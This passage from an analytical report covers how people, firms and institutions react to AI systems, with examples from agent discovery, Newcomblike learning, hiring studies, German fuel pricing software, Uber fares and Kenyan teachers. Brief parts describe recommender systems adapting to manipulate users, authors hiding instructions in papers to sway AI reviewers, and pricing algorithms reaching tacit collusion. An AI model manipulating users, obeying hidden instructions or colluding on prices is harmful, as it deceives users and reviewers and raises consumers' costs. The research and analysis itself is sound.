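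The procedure so far relies on someone knowing who the agents are. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes identifying them by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would set a different price, so it is an agent. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

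Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slides the opposite way. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so it chooses right. If the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it chooses left instead.

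The algorithm takes a list of variables, including the mechanism behind each one, and the results of experiments on them.

1. Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, and vary one of the pair. If the distribution of the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair in both directions. For the mouse, this reveals arrows into its decision rule from the slipperiness of the ice and from the location of the cheese.
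2. For each arrow into a mechanism from another mechanism, test whether the variable at its tail matters for its own sake. To do so, stop that variable from affecting anything further down the line and see whether the response persists. Once the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it finds cheese, it stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means. Finding cheese has no further effects to remove, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is.
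3. Test whether the response has a purpose. Cut the responding variable off from its own consequences. If the mouse's choice of direction no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt its rule to the location of the cheese, and the response should vanish. If a response persists, it wasn't for the sake of the consequences.
4. Keep the arrows that pass both tests. Each runs from something an agent values to a decision that agent makes. Assign decisions and values to the same agent if these arrows connect them.

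Intervening on a mechanism reveals an agent only if the agent can notice the change. Kenton and colleagues explain this with repeated trials. To change a mechanism, the experimenter moves the cheese in every trial until the mouse has had time to learn. If the experimenter moves it in only one trial, after the mouse has formed a habit, the habit doesn't change and the mouse seems as unresponsive as the rock. The bank's unannounced week was like that single trial, which is why the fraudsters' behavior looked like a fixed percentage.

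The proof that the algorithm works assumes that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and that every agent responds optimally each time. A bank can change its own rule for a few months, but it can't hold its rivals' rules fixed or make stolen money worthless. Kenton and colleagues suggest automating the method where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations, and also using it for thought experiments. A bank can still imagine that the marker no longer affected a payment's chances and ask who would keep removing it. Fraudsters would stop, but a payment app whose routine update happens to strip the marker would continue, because its developers were never trying to get past the bank.

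Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of case that the algorithm gets wrong. It merges agents who share a goal, such as a person and a robot assistant that both want whatever the person wants. It also misses agents who benefit only from how others respond to their rule. Suppose a bank sues fraudsters at a loss, and gains only because the threat deters future ones. No single lawsuit affects anything the bank values, so the algorithm would not recognize the choice to sue as a decision. This is a serious omission from a list of who can react, because regulators and courts often act to deter.

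The definition also requires deciding what to include in an agent. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would not change if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, a trained AI model with frozen weights doesn't adapt, but the model together with its training process does. If the bank retrains its fraud detector every month on recent cases, the detector's rule will change in response to the fraudsters' rule, so the bank also needs a row in the table.

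Retraining can create an arrow that the designers did not intend. One proposal for stopping recommendation systems from manipulating users is to reward the systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions will change the model, which will then change what the system recommends. The system would still adapt to its own influence on people.

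### When an AI agent's actions count as interventions

An AI agent that sends messages, runs code or edits databases produces a stream of actions and results. It would be convenient if it could read causal effects straight from that record. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove a theorem on when it can. Let A(X ← x) be an action by which the agent sets X to x. If the agent's control signal alone determines the action, independently of X's usual causes and of the random noise in X, then for every other variable Y

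P(Y | A(X ← x)) = P(Y | do(X = x))

The condition rules out confounding by requiring the action to have the same effect as the ideal intervention that the do-operator represents. A bank would meet it by blocking on the toss of a coin, but not by blocking more when fraud is rising.

The proof has two steps. First, the action disconnects X from its usual equation. Second, all the other equations stay unchanged, so the system behaves exactly like the model with X set by hand. The condition on the action guarantees the first step but not the second, which comes from the modularity assumption. Chang and Geng build this assumption into their causal models at the outset, as the premise that mechanisms are independent of one another.

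The premise is often safe for physical systems. Kenton and colleagues give the standard example of altitude and air temperature, which obey the same relation in every country. They also show that the premise fails for agents, because an agent's decision rule depends on the mechanisms that affect which choice is best for it. Chang and Geng tested their approach in a simulation with a hidden common cause. A learner that used the results of interventions came to reject a false causal link within about 50 episodes, while one rewarded only for outcomes became 99% confident in it. This is good evidence that interventions help against confounding, but the simulation had no other agents, so it provides no evidence about systems in which agents react.

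The premise can fail when fraudsters observe the action. Suppose a coin toss each Monday decides whether the bank blocks marked payments that week, and the fraudsters can tell at once whether the block is on. A model that fixes the marked share at 80% predicts that a block will stop 80 of 100 frauds, but the fraudsters drop the marker from 60 payments, so the block stops only 20. Adding an arrow from the block to the marker easily fixes the model. The fraudsters' equation then describes how they respond to what they see, and it can stay the same when the bank acts.

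Anticipation is harder to deal with. Suppose the fraudsters cannot see the result of the toss but know the probability π of a block, and the share of fraud that carries the marker is 0.8 − 0.6π. That gives 80% if the bank never blocks and 20% if it always does. With a fair coin the share is 50% every week, whichever way the coin lands. The block stops 50 frauds in a week when it is on and none when it is off, so the experiment finds an effect of 50. The randomization is sound, and more weeks of data would only make that estimate more precise. Yet a block that nobody expected would stop 80 frauds, and a permanent one would stop 20. The model needs the bank's rule as a variable, because the fraudsters are responding to π, which is the same in both kinds of week. An arrow from the block to the marker wouldn't capture that response.

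### Reacting to a policy in advance

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies AI systems that learn in such a setting. It opens with the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful days look better because they have fewer accidents. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

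The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open one with money in it. Someone who can predict the person's policy has filled the closed box only if they expect the person to leave the open one. In the version used by Bell and colleagues, the open box holds 5 and a full closed box holds 10. If p is the probability that the person takes only the closed box, taking only that box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both therefore earns 5 more for any given p, but a person who always does so earns 5, while one who always takes only the closed box earns 10.

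Many reinforcement-learning systems estimate a value for each action from experience and choose the highest-valued action more and more often. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a system settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that no action would do better than the ones it takes when the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which is the worst available policy.

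The randomized block has the same structure.

| Probability of a block | Share of fraud marked | Frauds stopped in a week with a block | Average stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 40% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20 |

However often the system blocks, a week with the block stops more fraud than a week without it. A system that learns the value of each action will therefore block more and more often until it always blocks, which stops 20 frauds a week. Blocking at random in two weeks out of three would stop an average of 26.7 a week, because more fraudsters would still be willing to risk the marker. These figures assume a straight-line response, but the system would make the same mistake with many other response curves.

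Sometimes the system may never settle. Bell and colleagues ran learners on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. The learners kept switching between moves, in cycles that grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues could not prove that this goes on forever. Still, a before-and-after comparison in such a system would depend on where in the cycle it started and stopped.

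An alternative is to learn the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small problems of this type. The bank would try several values of π, keeping each long enough for fraudsters to come to expect it.

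A Newcomblike model only has to describe how the environment responds to each policy, not how the other agents choose. Bell and colleagues argue that this suits human drivers, who probably don't reason well about rare crashes and work from a simplified idea of what the car will do. The drawback is that the model takes the response as given, whereas a game in which everyone plays a best response derives it from what people want.

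Because other agents can react to what they anticipate, the AI system's source code and other copies of the system also belong under "can observe" in the inventory. Even if the system acts at random, anyone with its source code may be able to work out or estimate the probabilities of its actions. Agents can also learn these probabilities by observing other copies. A fraudster who has spent a month testing payments at one bank already knows the rule at every other bank that uses the same software, and may never send those banks a marked payment.

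## Measured reactions in hiring and assessment

Some of the best measurements of how strongly people react to an AI system come from hiring and job placement, where researchers can vary what people know about the system and count applications, meetings and job offers.

### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

People can adapt to an AI system before it makes any decision about them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI system to assess them with people who expected a human to do it. Those who expected AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Nobody had told them how the system would score them, so they were reacting to their guess about what it rewards.

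| Study | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement on Upwork | 278 freelancers | Self-rating, 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach to a task, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Self-description, with a third group not assessed | 1,138 | Analytical approach to a task, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
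| Application to join a research pool | 1,789 | Total rank of four analytical traits (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 |

The gaps in the first three rows are between a quarter and just under half of a standard deviation. The Upwork applicants were seeking real work, but the platform could not guarantee random assignment. The last study is more convincing because it combined random assignment with a real decision. Participants ranked eight traits, four of which were analytical, by how well each trait described them. Someone who favored neither the analytical traits nor the others would score 18, the median for people who expected a human assessor.

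The unassessed group in the third study averaged 5.42. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised the score by 0.18, and expecting an AI assessor raised it by 0.43, more than twice as much.

To see whether such shifts could change who gets a job, Goergen and colleagues simulated an employer that accepts only people who score above 6. In the simulation, 27% of participants would get the job if AI assessed them but not if a human did. Some participants' scores would probably also have crossed that cutoff if the same assessor had assessed them twice, so the reaction may not account for the full 27%.

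The reaction would make a common test of hiring software unreliable. In this test, a firm runs the software on old applications to see whom it would have picked and how well those people later performed. The old applicants were writing for human recruiters, while applicants who are told about the AI system, as laws in the European Union and New York City require, may present themselves differently. In the terms of causal games, the test changes the firm's decision but gives applicants no chance to respond to the firm's new rule.

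Two further experiments changed what people believed about AI. In the first, with 2,321 participants, some had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median rank total was 20, the same as with a human assessor, compared with 18 for people who expected an algorithm and didn't do the exercise. In the second, with 2,370 participants, some read that it was a mistake to think algorithms cannot process emotions. This reversed the effect. Their median was 21, compared with 20 under a human assessor and 19 under an ordinary algorithm. The reaction therefore depends on popular beliefs about AI, so an estimate of its size may go out of date as those beliefs change.

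The wording of the notice matters too. When applicants learned that AI would handle the first stages but a human would make the final decision, their median fell halfway between those of the other two groups. None of these studies told people which answers would score well. An experiment with phone data in Kenya did provide that kind of information, and it is relevant to predicting how people will react to untried rules.

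### Caseworkers who see a prediction

Staff who receive an AI system's output can also react in ways its designers did not intend. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a field experiment at the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each new job seeker would be out of work. Between October 2013 and February 2014, 86 caseworkers handled 3,183 job seekers and saw the prediction for a random half of them. The service hoped that caseworkers would put more effort into people at risk of long unemployment.

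Instead, they put more effort into people with good prospects. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less, showing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points and the chance of leaving unemployment for a job within three months by about 7 points. Across all job seekers, the two effects were 0.9 and 1.5 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero, so an evaluation that reported only averages would have missed the reaction.

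The algorithm's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%. But showing caseworkers a prediction made it more likely to come true. When predictions stayed hidden, job seekers predicted to have a short spell of unemployment were no more likely to find work within three months than those predicted to have a medium one (91 to 180 days). When caseworkers saw the predictions, the first group was about 7 percentage points more likely to find work in that time. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy on job seekers whose predictions were shown would therefore credit it with the results of the caseworkers' extra effort. A forecast of the program's benefits would also be wrong if it assumed that caseworkers would help the people the service wanted them to help.

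Arni and Körtner explain the reaction by the caseworkers' concern for their reputations. If supervisors can see that the algorithm expected someone to find work quickly, a long spell of unemployment looks like the caseworker's fault. Let p be the predicted duration and b the duration the caseworker expects without extra effort. If supervisors allow κp days, and effort e shortens the expected duration to b(1 − e), the least effort that avoids blame is

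e = 1 − κp/b

With κ = 1 and b = 100 days, the model gives an effort of 0.2 for a prediction of 80 days and 0.4 for a prediction of 60 days. It also implies that caseworkers will try hardest when the target is strict but within reach. This fits the data, in which a short prediction raised early meetings by about 13 points when the caseworker also expected a short spell, but had no effect when the caseworker expected 91 to 180 days.

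When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work soon, which counts against the simpler explanation that they always favor easy cases. The reputation explanation fits the results but remains a theory, because the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. There may also have been interference between the groups, since every caseworker handled both and could have taken time for the extra meetings from people whose predictions were hidden.

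### Cover letters written with AI

Job applicants can use AI themselves, and employers then react to the applications. Freelancer.com is a website where freelancers bid for short jobs, usually with a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 it launched a tool that writes the letter from the job advertisement. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million bids for about 107,000 jobs before and after the launch.

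They first asked whether the tool helped the people who had it. For 17,759 workers, they compared the change in callbacks among those with access and those without, counting a callback when the employer opened a private chat. Access raised the callback rate by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7.02%. Many people with access did not use the tool, so the implied effect of using it was larger, at 3.56 points. The statistical evidence for both figures is weak, and the gain faded after two months, possibly because employers learned to spot AI-written letters. They also assumed that the effects of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the tool's launch, had already settled.

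Meanwhile the letters became less useful to employers. Cui and colleagues measured how well each letter was tailored to the job by comparing its words with those of the advertisement. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. Employers relied a little more on workers' past reviews, whose link with callbacks rose by 5%. These are before-and-after comparisons, but the declines were similar in size after allowing for the release of GPT-4. An estimate from older data of how much a tailored letter improves a worker's chances would now be far too high, even though workers had used the tool for only about 17% of letters.

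### Why the gain shrinks when everyone has the tool

The 0.43 points measure an advantage over workers without the tool, and part of that advantage may come at their expense. About 85% of bids came from workers with access, so if the total number of callbacks were fixed, the 0.43 points would consist of a gain of 0.065 for them and a loss of 0.365 for everyone else. (The gains and losses balance, because 0.85 × 0.065 and 0.15 × 0.365 are both about 0.055.) If everyone then got the tool, nobody would have an advantage and the gain would be zero.

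The study estimates something close to an own-treatment effect, while a platform deciding whether to give everyone the tool needs to know the global effect. Cui and colleagues point out that competition between workers violates the no-interference assumption. They found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, as one would expect if the tool mostly changed who won jobs and not how many were won.

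Employers can also change how they read the letters. In Cui and colleagues' model, a letter's quality h is the worker's ability plus some noise, and the tool adds a fixed amount A. An employer who sees the letter but not whether the worker had the tool estimates the worker's ability as

E[ability | h] = μ + k(h − μ − A·g(h))

Here μ is average ability, k (between 0 and 1) reflects how reliable letters were before AI, and g(h) is the probability that someone with a letter of quality h has the tool. Take μ = 0, k = 0.5 and A = 1, and let half of the workers have the tool. Before AI, a letter of quality 1 indicated an ability of 0.5. Now g(h) is about 0.56 and the same letter indicates an ability of only 0.22, so a worker who writes a letter of that quality without the tool gets less than half as much credit for it as before.

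If every worker has the tool, g(h) = 1, and employers subtract the same amount from every letter. They then judge each worker as they would have without the tool. In this model, the harm comes from employers not knowing who had help. But this result depends on the tool helping everyone equally. On Freelancer.com it helped weaker writers more, so subtracting a constant can't restore the original differences between letters.

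### Who gets the job

Who gets hired can change even when the number of hires stays stable. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined this on the same website, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score how well each proposal addressed the job. Before the release of ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. By spring and summer 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15.

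Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get a higher score, and those who won a job with a high-scoring proposal were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating. In the later data, the score no longer predicted five-star completion. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, workers who spent less time tended to get higher scores.

These measurements do not show how able the hired workers were. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model based on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, in which an action that takes effort reveals ability if it takes able people less effort. Here the action is writing a tailored proposal. They estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that reveal nothing about ability.

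| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit from the market | Up by less than 1% |

Employers lose almost nothing overall because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. The simulation isolates the loss of the signal, so it leaves out other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive. It also models a larger change than the one measured, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a good proposal. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

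Better letters do not always lead to more interviews, even for the people who have the tool. In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, had 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four multinational companies. A random group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know about the experiment's two groups, rated that group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher but were no more likely to want to interview the writers. (The other group happened to have better CVs, which the analysis took into account.)

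This seems to be because ChatGPT mostly improved the standard parts of a letter, such as the introduction and conclusion, while recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. Anyone who forecast that better-rated letters would bring more interviews would have been wrong. But the students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so this limit may no longer hold.

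Abbas Nejad and colleagues then asked 401 recruiters to evaluate some of the letters. Without being told which writers had used AI, recruiters could identify them no better than chance. Being told did not change the average rating, but recruiters rated the best letters written without AI higher and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Disclosure may therefore preserve some of a good letter's value, at least if applicants disclose honestly. In simulations from a model calibrated to the two experiments, worse matches between workers and firms caused a loss of up to 0.8%.

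### When a reaction adds information

AI can also make applications more informative. Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School explained how to Benzell and Fradkin, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview about his paper of the same name. What matters in his model is whether AI gives the larger boost to skilled applicants or to unskilled ones. If q is an applicant's skill without AI and b is the boost, the quality of the application is q + b, and its covariance with skill is

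Cov(q + b, q) = Var(q) + Cov(q, b)

Suppose a weak applicant's work rates 4 and a strong applicant's rates 6. If AI adds 2 points to only the weak applicant's work, both rate 6 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 2 points to only the strong applicant's work, the ratings are 4 and 8, and the difference is easier to see. Cowgill gives art as an example of the second case. Someone with artistic training can get better results from an image generator by describing the picture more precisely, so an employer might want artists to use one when they apply. The type of test matters too. Strong applicants have little room to improve on a test where many of them already score near the maximum, but an open-ended task gives them a chance to score further above weaker applicants.

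The measurements so far mostly suggest that AI weakens the signal in applications. AI gave weaker writers the larger boost both on Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment. According to Cui and colleagues, Cowgill's experiment with job applications and startup pitches found that AI made employers and investors worse at screening. Benzell suggested that this is to be expected because people who apply for the same job tend to be about equally productive overall, so those who are worse at the tasks AI can do are probably better at the tasks it can't. For now, only theory, anecdotes and some small studies support the view that AI sharpens the signal.

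Manipulation can be informative if only some people find it worthwhile. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) models academic reviewers who can hand their work to an AI system, and authors who can hide instructions in a paper to sway it. If AI reviews are cheap, reviewers may stop reading papers, and if the reviews are also poor, peer review collapses. A moderate chance of detection can prevent this. Only authors with weak papers then take the risk, so finding a hidden instruction shows that the paper is weak, which gives reviewers a reason to read some papers themselves. When AI reviews are reasonably accurate, this benefit disappears and strict detection is better. The result is purely theoretical.

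The same logic could apply to the fraud example. Suppose 30 of the 60 payments from which fraudsters removed the marker now carry a trace of the alteration, and honest payments never do. The bank would stop 50 frauds a week instead of 20 if it blocked payments with either the marker or the trace, at least until the fraudsters found out. If ordinary checkout software left the same trace on honest payments, the bank would block those payments too.

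## Measured reactions of competitors, markets and institutions

On Freelancer.com, an AI writing tool gave workers an advantage that would probably shrink if everyone had the tool. At German gas stations, by contrast, pricing software raised profit margins only where every nearby competitor also used it, so a station that tried it alone would have measured no effect.

### Pricing software at German gas stations

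In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened at German gas stations after algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software uses machine learning to set prices from data on costs, sales and competitors' prices. German stations must report every price change to a government agency in real time, so the researchers could see the prices, but they had no record of which stations had bought the software.

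They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the procedure in a summary with the same title:

1. Track four behaviors at each station: how many times a day it changes its price, how fast it responds to a competitor's change, and how strongly its price responds to crude oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each behavior, test every week as the possible date of a lasting change, and keep the week with the strongest statistical evidence.
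3. Count the station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two behaviors fall within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations qualified. Most of these changes in behavior date from the summer of 2017, when the vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available. One behavior can change for many reasons, and two may sometimes change together by chance, but chance would not cluster the dates in this way.

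Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't. A good manager, for instance, might both buy the software and find other ways to raise profits. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption that came from a station's brand, since headquarters can subsidize new technology at all its stations. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of this support. This works if the brand's support affects margins only through the software. If a brand changed its pricing in some other way at the same time, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the software.

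On average, adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by roughly 15%. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and did not rise otherwise.

A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38%, when both did. The estimates vary between versions of the study. The 2021 draft tracked three behaviors, counted 30% of stations as adopters and found an average margin gain of 9%. A 2020 draft by Assad put the gain with two adopters at 28%. No version found a gain when only one station adopted.

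The draft also shows how the software may have raised margins. Once both stations had it, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its price increases. Suppose each station sells 1,000 liters a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. One of them cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 1,500 liters, earning €120 a day, until the other matches the cut and both earn €80. If matching takes eight days, the station that cut its price earns €1,120 over ten days, more than the €1,000 it would have earned without the cut. If matching takes one day, it earns €840, less than if it had kept its original price.

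Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without any agreement. The researchers stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. If the stations did, the vendor's system might have coordinated them by pooling their data. Regulators would need to respond differently to that than to separate systems that had learned to react to each other.

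Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A chain that tried it at one station in each town would have found no effect, and so would a six-month study of towns where every station had it.

### Online sellers and language models

Pricing software can also start a price war. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines online merchants that adopted automatic repricing tools. Their prices fell by about 17%, and prices in their markets fell by about 10%. The toolmakers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

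If both changes happened in the same market, they would nearly cancel out, because 0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006. An estimate made before resetting would show that automation cut prices by about a tenth, while one made afterwards would show almost no change. But resetting was still rare in the data, even though the sample included only products for which at least one merchant used a repricing tool.

The tools behind those real-market figures were not language models, and the evidence on language models comes mainly from simulations. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent AI agents, including some built on language models, reached prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. The real-world case it cites is the German gas stations, whose software dates from 2017.

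One explanation for the simulated results is that the algorithms explore too little. An algorithm that settles on a high price and seldom tries a lower one may never discover that undercutting would raise the seller's profit. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that forcing algorithms to explore pushes prices back toward the competitive level. That work concerns reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to a language model that follows written instructions.

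A simulation also can't establish how large the effect would be in a real market, where customers can leave, new sellers can enter and regulators can intervene. It is better suited to a test that Clark and Ershov propose, in which a regulator runs a pricing algorithm through invented scenarios and flags it for punishing competitors that cut prices. That test requires knowing only what the algorithm does. Measuring the effect of language models on actual prices would require a record of which sellers use them, when each started and whether their competitors use them.

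### Uber's fare changes

Uber sets the fares in a city, but drivers decide how many hours to work. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) studies what happened when Uber changed its base fare, using data from 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees.

In the first week after a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6%, and by the eighth week the gain was about 1%. By the end of the 25-week study period, the estimated effect was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

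The gain disappeared because drivers spent more of their working time without a passenger. Over the whole period, a 10% higher fare had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working time spent with passengers | −7% |
| Average surge multiplier | −2% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of passenger travel | −2.5% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero |

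The surge multiplier is the factor by which Uber's algorithm raises the base fare when too few drivers are available. A driver's hourly earnings are roughly the base fare times the surge multiplier times the share of time spent with passengers. Multiplying the three changes gives 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 = 1.003, so hourly earnings barely rose despite the 10% increase in the base fare. The figures also imply that drivers worked about 5% more hours in total, since 0.975 / 0.93 = 1.048.

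Hall and colleagues explain the adjustment with a model. Let p be the price of an hour of travel and x the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. Waiting has a cost to passengers, φ(x), which rises with x because the nearest free car is farther away when drivers are busy. Carrying passengers costs a driver an extra c per hour, so an hour of work brings in (p − c)x. If D is the amount of travel passengers want and H the number of hours drivers work, the market balances when

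D(p + φ(x)) = x · H((p − c)x)

A higher price reduces the left side, because passengers want less travel, and increases the right side, because drivers work more. x has to fall to restore the balance. A lower x shortens waits, which brings back some passengers, and it reduces the travel that each hour of work provides. The model therefore predicts that drivers will be less busy, but only data could show whether they will earn more per hour, because p rises while x falls.

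Uber's pricing team chose fares mainly by looking at how busy drivers were, not at random, and conditions in cities with idle drivers might have been about to change anyway. But earnings showed no worrying trend before the fare changes, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at cuts or only at increases. These checks make a hidden cause less likely but can't rule one out.

According to Hall and colleagues, press reports about leaked spreadsheets suggest that Uber's own forecasts left out the adjustment. The spreadsheets calculated how many more trips a driver would need after a fare cut to earn the same amount, without allowing for changes in demand or in the hours drivers worked.

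Drivers can undo most of the gain without foresight or any strategy aimed at Uber, because each driver only has to work more when the pay is good. If Uber had raised pay for only a few drivers in a city, their extra hours would hardly have reduced anyone's trips, and the gain would probably have lasted. This is why some experiments treat whole markets. The market adjusted, but waits stayed shorter and fares stayed higher than before. Hall and colleagues conclude that fare increases probably left passengers worse off and drivers slightly better off.

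### Kenya's contract teachers

Political reactions are harder to measure because small pilots seldom provoke them. A non-AI experiment in Kenya happened to be under way when such a reaction began. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three equal groups. Schools in one group received no extra teacher. Schools in the other two received funds to hire one on a fixed-term contract. The charity World Vision managed the program in one of these groups, and the Ministry of Education managed it in the other.

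The contracts were the same in both groups. They paid far less than a civil service job, and a school could replace a teacher whose work was unsatisfactory. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that teachers on such contracts improved learning.

After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and math than pupils in schools without a contract teacher. In the government's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These figures are adjusted for earlier test scores, which happened to be higher in the government's schools. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 in the charity's schools and 0.12 in the government's. Bold and colleagues found no sign of a faulty randomization and give good reasons for adjusting, but the result is less secure because the gap depends on the adjustment.

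The experiment began in June 2010. In October, before it had produced any results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs at union wages, sued, and eventually called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made the 18,000 teachers permanent civil servants. Researchers tested the pupils the following month.

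That deal did not cover the teachers in the experiment. Bold and colleagues argue that it affected them anyway, because a fixed-term contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher believes it might end. Teachers working for the government had reason to expect permanent jobs too, while teachers working for the charity did not.

Several findings fit this explanation. Among the government's contract teachers, 38% felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. In the government's schools, the program's effect on test scores was about 0.29 standard deviations lower if the teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.26 lower if one of the 18,000 teachers worked at the same school. Neither factor made a detectable difference in the charity's schools.

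From these comparisons, Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap between the charity and the government to the political backlash. They rightly call the evidence only suggestive, because contact with the union was not randomly assigned and the schools it visited may have differed in other ways.

Ordinary administrative problems may explain some of the rest. The government paid its teachers three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and an extra month's delay was associated with a drop in scores equal to about a third of the gap. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits. Those problems could have hurt a government program of any size, but the union was fighting a plan for 18,000 jobs and might well have ignored a pilot with 128. Likewise, a trial of an AI tutor in a hundred schools would provide little evidence of how teachers' unions would respond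 to a plan to use it in every school.

The national program also differed from the versions that had worked. In the experiment, some school committees learned how to supervise the new teacher. Government schools with that training, higher pay and central hiring gained 0.53 standard deviations. The national program dropped the training, and the closest version in the experiment had an estimated effect of −0.25 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. Each of these versions covered only four government schools, so the comparison is weak, but it is still a reason not to treat every program called "contract teachers" as the same intervention.

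### Rules that institutions have changed because of AI

Institutions have begun to rewrite their rules in response to AI. Some of these changes are well documented, but no one has yet estimated their effects.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes its new rules for 2027 to AI tools, which have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to two related conferences had already risen by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules.

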